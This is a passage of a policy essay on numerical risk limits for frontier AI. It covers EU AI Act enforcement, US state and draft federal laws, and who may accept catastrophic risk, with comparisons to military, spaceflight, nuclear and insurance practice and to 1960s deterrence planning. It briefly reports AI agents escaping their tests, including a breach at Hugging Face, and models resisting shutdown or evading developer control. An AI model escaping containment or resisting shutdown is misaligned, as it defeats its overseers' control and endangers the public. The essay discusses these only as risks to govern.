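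The report also has to list foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. This is one of the chapter's best requirements, because it makes the developer say what would prove it wrong. If one of those conditions occurs, or a near miss gives good reason to doubt the argument, the developer has to update the report. It also normally has to update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

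Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A developer that can't find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them but must account for the extra uncertainty. Developers must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that run from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and ten for a death.

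One exemption relies on marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to follow the chapter's security rules for a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But each stronger open-weight release exempts more models from those rules, which is the moving baseline that earlier critics warned about.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

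The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a developer (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code (*Article 92*). The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (*Article 93*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

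The standard for a recall is vague. The Commission can request extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". To request a recall, it only has to meet the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". This lets the Commission act quickly on a danger that nobody foresaw, but developers can't tell in advance how much risk would lead to a recall.

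So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some dealt with security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told a journalist who had asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents. It does not appear to have ordered one since.

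Staffing may limit how much the EU regulator can check. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

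### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they review both before a release. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, lists further duties to report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence, and protect whistleblowers.

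New York's RAISE Act uses a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that state rules in this area also include third-party audits. SB 53, however, only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

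None of these laws, including Illinois's SB 315, contains a numerical probability. A developer that promised to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 100 could comply with California's SB 53 as fully as one that promised 1 in a million. The state can fine a developer for breaking its promises, but the law doesn't let officials block a release if the promises are too weak. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework also can't fail it for promising too little.

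SB 53 may discourage developers from publishing numerical risk estimates, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer "low" to "1 in 20,000" because "low" is much harder to prove false.

A developer can also write a legally binding framework that is weaker than its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticises Anthropic for adding a "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to avoid rigid technical rules, but the weaker framework leaves the state with less to enforce.

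### The suspension of two Claude models

The US government has taken frontier models off the market without an AI safety law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic halted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of restrictions under US export controls. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day.

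Neither that account nor other news coverage of the episode mentions an estimate of the models' risk or a risk limit they had exceeded. The government may have had good reasons that it kept secret. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer during those 18 days, whether officials learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, or whether the government's reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk. Other developers also couldn't tell what they would have to change to avoid the same treatment.

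The episode does show that a government can stop a model within days. Speed matters if a model is helping someone prepare an attack, and a regulator that first had to prove that the risk exceeded 1 in 5,000 might act too late. But an emergency power can coexist with a risk limit. Officials could suspend a model on suspicion and then have to explain, within a fixed time, which limit they think it exceeds.

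### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would make such suspensions much harder. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable" and "imminent" risk of harm above the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The state laws cover more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

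Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков* links this rule to the suspension in June.

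Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable response to an unexplained suspension, because the government would have to present its evidence. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. That is 50 times the hypothetical developer's limit, but a judge could easily find that no attack is imminent. The most dangerous models might not meet the test until someone had begun to use them for an attack.

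RBC-Ukraine reports that sceptics also see a conflict of interest in letting developers pay their evaluators, and think the high thresholds leave out present problems such as AI agents hacking websites. Under the draft, the payment could not depend on the result, but if a developer can choose its evaluator, a strict one may still lose the next contract. The written rule in the EU's Code is stricter, requiring outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, but an evaluator that relies on developers' fees raises the same concern.

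The draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin thinks it would prevent states from blocking dangerous models while setting an "enormously high bar" for the federal government. thezvi doubts that passing the bill would be clearly better than passing nothing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

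Anthropic replied that the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". In an answer to Calvin that thezvi reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and had wanted a stronger version. He had also argued publicly in June that the government should have the power to block releases, when that position was much less popular. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the draft better.

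His record is evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, but it isn't evidence against Calvin's point about how high the bar is. In June, the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Whether this draft is strong enough to justify overriding the states depends largely on how a judge would interpret "imminent".

On 5 November the bill was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The News reports that senators from both parties have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks.

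### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

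The accord could improve governance, where the companies' own policies score poorly, if the companies follow it. But each company still decides how much risk to accept and could ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

### Why regulators leave the number open

The most obvious reason is that the estimates are weak. The Code acknowledges that scientific data may not yet permit a complete assessment. Under a strict limit, a careful developer might fail because it reports a wide range of risk estimates, while a careless one passes with a confident guess.

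A government that states a numerical limit also admits that it will tolerate some deaths. Suppose a regulator allowed each of 15 developers a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing an event that kills more than 50 people. If all of them reached that limit and the events were separate, the regulator would be permitting about one such event every 333 years. After an attack, newspapers would print that figure next to photographs of the victims. Requiring risk to be "acceptable", without giving a number, carries far less political risk. Officials rarely give this as a reason for avoiding numbers, so one can only guess how much it influences them.

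However, a rule that risk must be "acceptable" also allows some deaths, possibly many more than a numerical limit would. If each of the 15 developers privately accepted a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14% a year. All 15 could report that their risk was acceptable, and the Code contains no number that the AI Office could use to object. Britain's limit for industrial sites and the US limit for aircraft failures show that governments can publish such figures and keep the public's support.

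The Oxford research group AIGI (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept and sets a definite point at which stricter precautions begin. Such a limit is useful even when the risk estimates are poor, because it helps a developer and a regulator who disagree find out whether they disagree about the danger or about how much danger to allow. It would also protect developers from arbitrary treatment, since a government that suspended one model while leaving a riskier one on sale would have to explain why.

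Regulators could introduce a limit gradually. The AI Office could first ask every developer for the numerical ranges that the Code already allows and the assumptions behind them. If two developers used similar filters and one claimed to stop ten times as many attacks as the other, the Office could send its evaluators to investigate the difference. It could then publish a provisional limit and keep capability thresholds as a separate requirement, so that no developer could pass on an optimistic estimate alone. A developer whose range extended above the limit would have to add safeguards or produce better evidence.

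## Who should accept the risk

An agency that published a limit would be deciding how much danger the public must live with, and good estimates alone would not give it the right to do so. Someone can know enough to judge a risk without bearing it or having the authority to impose it on others. A surgeon knows the most about the risk of an operation, but the patient bears that risk and can refuse it. With frontier AI, the staff of a few companies know the most, billions of people bear the risk, and it is unclear who may accept it for them.

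The consent of the people affected is one of several conditions that can make a risk acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists it alongside ALARP and the use of the best available technology, and adds that each condition reflects an ethical view that people rarely state. A numerical limit mainly protects total welfare, while a right to refuse protects individuals. A limit can also allow for fairness. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near places with especially vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

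Nobody can obtain consent from billions of people one by one, and if everyone's consent were required, one person could block any activity that puts them at risk, such as flights over their house. In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably qualifies, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. Frontier AI fits less well, because a handful of companies impose the risk on everyone else and people disagree about whether each person gains enough in return.

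### The candidates

Company executives have the best information and can act quickly. They can read evidence that outsiders see only with redactions, know which safeguards are currently working, and can stop a model within hours. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to give way to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But executives also profit from a launch, and the promise leaves the company to judge whether it is confident enough. Amodei himself says he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

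A board or a special trust can have much of the same information without the same financial interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust elects four of the seven directors, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). This protects the trust from investors who want a faster launch, but does not make it answerable to the people at risk. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees were to choose their own successors.

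A licensing agency can employ specialists, demand evidence and refuse permission, and it gains nothing from a launch. Its main weakness is that it can grow too close to the industry it regulates. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split up the commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A legislature has a better claim than any agency to accept the risk, since voters can remove its members and it can weigh the danger against everything else voters care about. But legislatures are slow, and few of their members could judge a safety case. A legislature also represents only its own country. If Congress accepted a risk of human extinction, about 96% of the people exposed would have had no vote.

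International bodies could represent the other 96% through their governments, though many of those governments are unelected. These bodies also tend to have little power over what happens inside a country. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it does not license reactors.

Experts seem unwilling to let either companies or governments decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 of the 379 invited experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Having companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. Those from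 the private sector agreed much less than the others that companies should have to notify an independent public body when they cross a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). The survey covers specialists in AI policy and research, so it is not evidence of what the public would accept.

### Higher signatures for graver risks

In the US military, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix of severity and probability to rate each hazard as low, medium, serious or high risk. A 2015 Defense Department policy assigned an official to accept risks at each level. The table shows the levels and officials for the worst category of harm, with the standard's example probabilities.

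| Chance over the system's life | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The acquisition executive of the armed service |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The officer in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The manager of the programme |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) has since replaced the part of the policy that listed these signatories, so the titles may have changed, but the principle is simple enough to adopt.

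The procedure for accepting a risk matters as much as the seniority of the person who signs. Under the procedure described in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept risk and document*, the appropriate official must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accidents or new data change the assessment of a risk, someone must accept the revised risk. An AI developer could adopt all of these rules now. Under them, OpenAI would have needed a signature accepting the risk of an escape before it ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and another once it knew that its agents could escape.

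Copying the matrix itself would be dangerous because its worst category starts at a single death, which puts a faulty ejection seat in the same column as human extinction. A programme manager alone could then accept a 1 in 2 million risk of extinction. The invented developer's yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 would count as "serious" for a model used for one year but "high" for a ten-year programme, because the total risk would reach 1 in 500. An AI version would need several more columns for larger harms and a rule against dividing a long programme into short ones to lower its rating.

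Requiring a more senior signature also doesn't make the decision independent, because everyone who signs works for the department that wants the weapon. In an AI company, moving a decision from a safety manager to the chief executive may give it to the person who gains most from the launch. The user representative is a more useful idea, because this person speaks for people who will be near the equipment. The AI equivalent would be someone outside the company who represents the public and can withhold agreement.

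### Passengers and people on the ground

Commercial spaceflight in the US relies on passengers' informed consent. Before a US company can fly a paying passenger, it must disclose in writing the known hazards, the possibility of unknown ones, and the safety record of vehicles that have carried people. It must also say that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for passengers. The passenger can ask questions before signing a consent form for that particular vehicle. Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of the passengers themselves, on the theory that adults may take such risks if they know about them.

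Spaceflight rules limit the risk to people under the flight path, who, unlike those on board, have not agreed to it. Launches may cause an average of no more than 1 casualty per 10,000 launches among the public as a whole, and any one person's chance of becoming a casualty may be no more than 1 in a million per launch. People exposed to frontier AI are mostly in the same position as those on the ground. Clicking "I agree" before using a chatbot might count as consent to a wrong answer, but it can't count as consent to a pandemic, least of all for people who never used the chatbot. By the reasoning of the spaceflight rules, the risk to people who haven't consented should have a firm limit. An AI developer with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people imposes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, about as many as the casualties expected from 100 launches at the collective limit.

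### Permission before operation

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must first persuade a public authority to allow it. In the traditional US procedure, the company submits a safety analysis, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff question it for months or years. An independent expert committee gives its own opinion, and people who could be affected can ask for a hearing if they raise a specific dispute about the application. The commission can issue a licence only after these steps, and only if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection.

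The burden of proof and the independent committee used in reactor licensing carry over well to AI, but the hearing is harder to transfer. People who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor can usually show that it affects them, whereas a widely available AI model could affect everyone on Earth. A reactor's design also stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may change its model every few weeks. An agency would so have to license a developer's process and a range of models, and review individual models only when they go beyond that range.

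Finland went further in separating the engineers' judgement of whether a plant was likely to be safe from the decision about whether the country should have it. Under its 1987 nuclear law, a new plant needed a preliminary safety assessment from the regulator, the agreement of the host municipality, and a government decision that the plant was good for society as a whole. Parliament then had to ratify the government's decision, which it did for the country's fifth reactor in 2002 by 107 votes to 92.

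### Paying for the damage instead

A developer may not need anyone's permission to risk accidents small enough that it could pay for all the harm. A company that bears the full cost of an accident has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent, and a regulator doesn't have to know which precautions those are. That reason is weaker when the damage could exceed what the company owns, because the company would not pay for the rest.

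Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about 10,000 deaths, and its entire market value of around $2 trillion would cover about 150,000. But its shares would be worth far less after a disaster on that scale, and the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases.

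Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing a million people. The expected damage is

1/100,000 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $130 million a year

but a company that can lose at most $131.8 billion faces an expected cost of only about $1.3 million a year. It would save money by rejecting a safeguard that cost $10 million a year and removed the danger completely.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts deal with this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the catastrophe the defendant risked, so that the company would pay while it still could. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the extra damages would be $130,000 for a possible 50 deaths and $2.6 billion for a possible million. The court would need the same uncertain estimates as a regulator. A coalition of advocacy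 groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

Insurance can help where liability is too weak. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner has too little reason to pay for fireproofing because some of the benefit goes to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn. Similarly, one insurer covering several AI developers might pay for safety research that all of them could use.

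The insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, however. If it sells $1 billion of cover against an event with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance, its expected payout is $200,000 a year, whether the event would cost $1 billion or $13 trillion. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes a warning of "potentially significant uninsured losses". *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

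Insurers are meanwhile withdrawing from less extreme AI risks, which leaves them no reason to inspect the safeguards against the risks they exclude. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states. State commissioners had reportedly approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies (CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026)).

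Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. Each US reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all reactor owners contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed the pool, Congress decides what to do. Japan made its operators liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. The government now puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, and the state had to take control of the plant's owner in 2012, which showed that taxpayers had already been carrying most of the risk.

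Even unlimited funds for compensation would not mean that the people at risk had consented. Compensation can pay to rebuild a burnt house or support a dead person's family, but after human extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 has 93 pages of risks. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", such as models that resist being shut down and people who use models to develop weapons (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, had 38 pages of risks (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

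Anthropic gives the warning because US law requires companies to tell investors what could hurt their investment. It therefore presents many of the dangers to the public as dangers to itself. For example, it says that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, it could face more safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation, all of which could "adversely affect our business". A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September described the same situation as labs "gambling with our lives", in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

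Investors had more than three weeks to read the prospectus before trading began on 19 November. They could refuse the $83 share price or limit how many shares they bought. Those who bought can lose no more money than they paid, and they share in any profits. Orders reportedly came to six times the number of shares available, which is good evidence that investors accepted the financial risk. The demand for shares doesn't show whether a farmer in Kenya accepts the physical risk, which he can't reduce by declining to buy them.

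The filing still has some value to the public. A company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to check them, and nobody at Anthropic can later claim that the danger was unforeseeable. But informed consent requires being able to refuse a risk as well as knowing about it.

### Asking the public

Surveys about AI catastrophe usually ask how likely people think it is, not how much risk they would tolerate. Someone who puts the probability at 50% might tolerate only 1%, or none. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The question came from a survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people gave a median of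 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

Other polls come closer to measuring how much risk people would tolerate, but they don't produce a number. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only about 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. This suggests most people want a strict limit, but "proven safe" could mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

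A survey of risk tolerance would have to specify the harm, the period and what people get in return. It could test the prediction by Beth Barnes of METR that most people would reject even a 1% risk in exchange for having AI sooner. The survey would ask one group, yes or no, whether they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of AI killing everyone in exchange for getting advanced AI ten years earlier. It would ask a second group the same question with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a third with a 1 in a million chance.

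If all three groups gave the same answers, the researchers would have learned people's attitude to AI but not how much risk they would accept. This is a real possibility, because people's answers may barely change with the size of the number they are given. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

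A citizens' panel gives people more time to consider the numbers. The organisers choose members at random to match the population, and the members hear from experts on several sides, discuss the evidence, and vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law before recommending a change, which two-thirds of voters supported in a 2018 referendum. A panel on AI could recommend a risk limit in the same way, leaving specialists to judge whether a model meets it. The organisers would have a lot of influence through their choice of experts, and the panel's advice wouldn't amount to the country's consent. Inviting anyone to respond is a poor substitute for a panel. When Schuett and colleagues put their questions on AI thresholds to the general public, 45 people responded, three of whom had also taken part in the expert survey.

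### Layers of authority

The parts that carry over from these fields could be combined into one system, in which larger risks need approval from someone further outside the company. The table shows one version for the invented developer, whose yearly limit of 1 in 5,000 equals 200 units of one-in-a-million risk.

| What the decision involves | Who has to accept the risk |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 units in total since January | A named executive |
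| More than 20 units, but within the limit | The board, with the agreement of an outside representative of the public |
| More than 200 units, or a credible way to kill a million people | A licensing agency, under limits set by the legislature |
| A credible way to kill most of humanity | The legislature, after agreement with other countries |

Counting the total since January prevents a team from avoiding the board by splitting a release. A harder problem is that whoever estimates the risk also chooses who signs. The best guess for the model in the earlier budget was 52.5 units, which would send the decision to the board, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 525, which would send it to the agency. Using the top of the range is safer but rewards developers for understating their uncertainty, so the outside representative should have an assessor who can widen the range.

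Anyone on duty should be able to stop a model. If it took a board meeting to halt an agent that had reached the internet, the agent would have hours to do damage. Only the level of authority that accepted the risk should be able to restart the model.

The top two layers may have too much to do. Developers themselves describe ways frontier models could kill enormous numbers of people, so a cautious reader of the table might send nearly every new model to the legislature. Members of parliament can't examine a model every month, but they can follow Finland's example and decide in principle whether to allow a type of system and on what conditions. The agency would then check each model against those conditions. A citizens' panel could advise members on the limit.

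No existing institution can fill the last row. The closest precedent is the Espoo Convention of 1991, which requires countries to notify and consult neighbours whose environment a project such as a reactor could seriously harm, but gives those neighbours no veto. Governments could start with a similar duty for AI. Until they agree on something stronger, the sensible way to treat the empty row is to apply the military rule that exposure can't begin without a signature. A country that follows this rule might see a less careful one go first. That is a reason to negotiate quickly, and perhaps for a legislature to act alone in an emergency, but it doesn't give a company's board the authority to accept the risk for everyone.

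## Comparison with nuclear deterrence planning

In the 1960s, US officials had to plan for a catastrophe that nobody had experienced, a war fought with hydrogen bombs. They had to decide how many nuclear weapons to buy and how much to spend on protecting Americans. Their most famous number was the amount of destruction they wanted to be able to cause, so it is a poor model for an AI risk limit. Their methods are more useful, and the military's limits on weapon accidents are a much closer precedent.

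### How much destruction was enough

Robert McNamara, US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the country's nuclear forces two tasks. In a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, now in the National Security Archive, he called the first "assured destruction". It meant being able to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies even after a well-executed surprise attack, to deter both from starting a war. The second, damage limitation, was to reduce harm to Americans if war came anyway.

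McNamara then had to decide how much damage would destroy a society. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first required enough weapons to kill 25–30% of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered the figures to 20–25% and 50%. No theory showed that Soviet leaders would risk losing 15% of their people but not 20%. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, called the lower figures a "judgment" that he made and the president and Congress accepted.

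The analysts had a reason for stopping near those figures. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) estimates the damage from increasing numbers of one-megaton warheads.

| Warheads that reach the Soviet Union | Deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
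| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The second 400 warheads destroy only one more percentage point of industry, because the first 400 have already hit the main industrial cities. The figures were less exact than they look. In his 1967 speech *"Mutual Deterrence"*, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry, while the table gives 30% and 76%. The analysts had presumably changed their assumptions.

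The United States also had to buy more warheads than it needed to deliver. Suppose each warhead has a 60% chance of surviving a surprise attack, an 80% chance of working and a 90% chance of getting through Soviet defenses. The chance of all three is about 43%, so delivering 400 warheads requires about 926. If only 30% survive the attack, the number doubles. The misuse model multiplies probabilities along a chain of stages in the same way, and both results are equally sensitive to an error at any one stage.

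### What protection was worth

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, compared the cost of protecting Americans with what the protection would achieve. It considered two packages of missile defenses, bomber defenses and shelters, and estimated what the Soviet Union might spend to restore its ability to retaliate.

| Package | Extra US investment | Possible Soviet response |
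|---|---|---|
| Limited missile defense of 25 cities | $10.3 billion | 200 mobile missiles, for about $10 billion |
| Heavy missile defense of 52 cities | $19.8 billion | 650 missiles, for about $20 billion |

McNamara refused to deploy the missile defenses because the Soviet Union could cancel much of their benefit for about the same price. He also rejected the goal of keeping American deaths very low in every kind of war, because this would be very expensive and probably impossible.

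He also estimated that adding shelter spaces to new buildings would cost $800 million and save another 3–4% of the population. Special shelters would cost a further $1 billion and save less than 1%, which he considered too little. With about 200 million Americans, the first programme would cost roughly $100–130 per life saved and the second more than $500.

But these are the costs if a war happens. If the chance of war during the shelters' lifetime were 1 in 100, the special shelters would cost more than $50,000 per life saved on average. Deciding whether to build them therefore required an assumption about the probability of war. In the declassified text, McNamara calls nuclear war "unlikely" but gives no probability. AI companies now similarly call a risk "low" without giving a probability.

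AI developers could still compare options the way McNamara did. He set out each option's price, the harm it would prevent and how an opponent might respond. A developer choosing between safeguards could do the same, including estimating how much effort an attacker would need to get around each one.

### Numbers that justified earlier decisions

The assured destruction criterion did not by itself determine the size of the US missile force. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number "acceptably large". McNamara could not show that the country needed that many. In the same passage, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, Bundy says the Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

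Admiral Arleigh Burke thought 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, while McNamara's 1964 figure was the equivalent of 400 megatons, according to Brookings. Burke wanted more submarines than were needed to carry 232 warheads, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack.

The criterion also didn't describe how the United States would fight. A review of the war plan from June 1964, obtained by the National Security Archive (2018), covers strikes on nuclear and conventional forces as well as cities and industry. Keith Payne, a critic of assured destruction, argues in a paper on the Brookings website (2012) that the method answered a very difficult question with "apparent mathematical precision".

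An AI developer that chose its limit after estimating its model's risk could likewise be using the limit to justify a decision it had already made. But a number that officials choose for political reasons can still restrain later decisions. McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 in his plans for 1968–72 and rejected several requests for more spending. A developer that publishes a limit to suit its current model may also find that the limit restricts its next one.

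### Raising the risk on purpose

A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor attack is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes an alternative, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A country makes this threat by creating a situation that could lead to nuclear war even if nobody wants it.

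Thomas Schelling's simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, the danger is real, and the second can end it by rowing. A country can create a similar danger by moving troops into a disputed area, where a mistake or a panicking officer could start a wider war.

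The risk has to be large enough to deter the opponent but small enough for the country making the threat to accept. Suppose war would cost each side 1,000 units, a piece of territory is worth 20 to the attacker, and keeping it is worth 50 to the defender. The attacker gives up if the risk of war is above

20 / 1,000 = 2%

and the defender would rather lose the territory if the risk is above

50 / 1,000 = 5%

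The threat works at any risk in between. Neither side can measure the risk that exactly, and Schelling points out that a country has to do something dangerous to raise it, because announcing a higher percentage isn't enough.

The risk to both sides also grows the longer the crisis lasts. Schelling discusses a threat that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for each week the enemy refuses to comply. After ten weeks the total risk is almost 10%, and after a year it is about 41%. If the enemy needs several weeks to withdraw, a larger weekly risk could cause the disaster before it can comply.

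Surviving a nuclear crisis doesn't show that it was safe. Schelling compares this to a person who survives one round of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next round less dangerous. For the same reason, an AI developer's record of no catastrophes is weak evidence that its systems are safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

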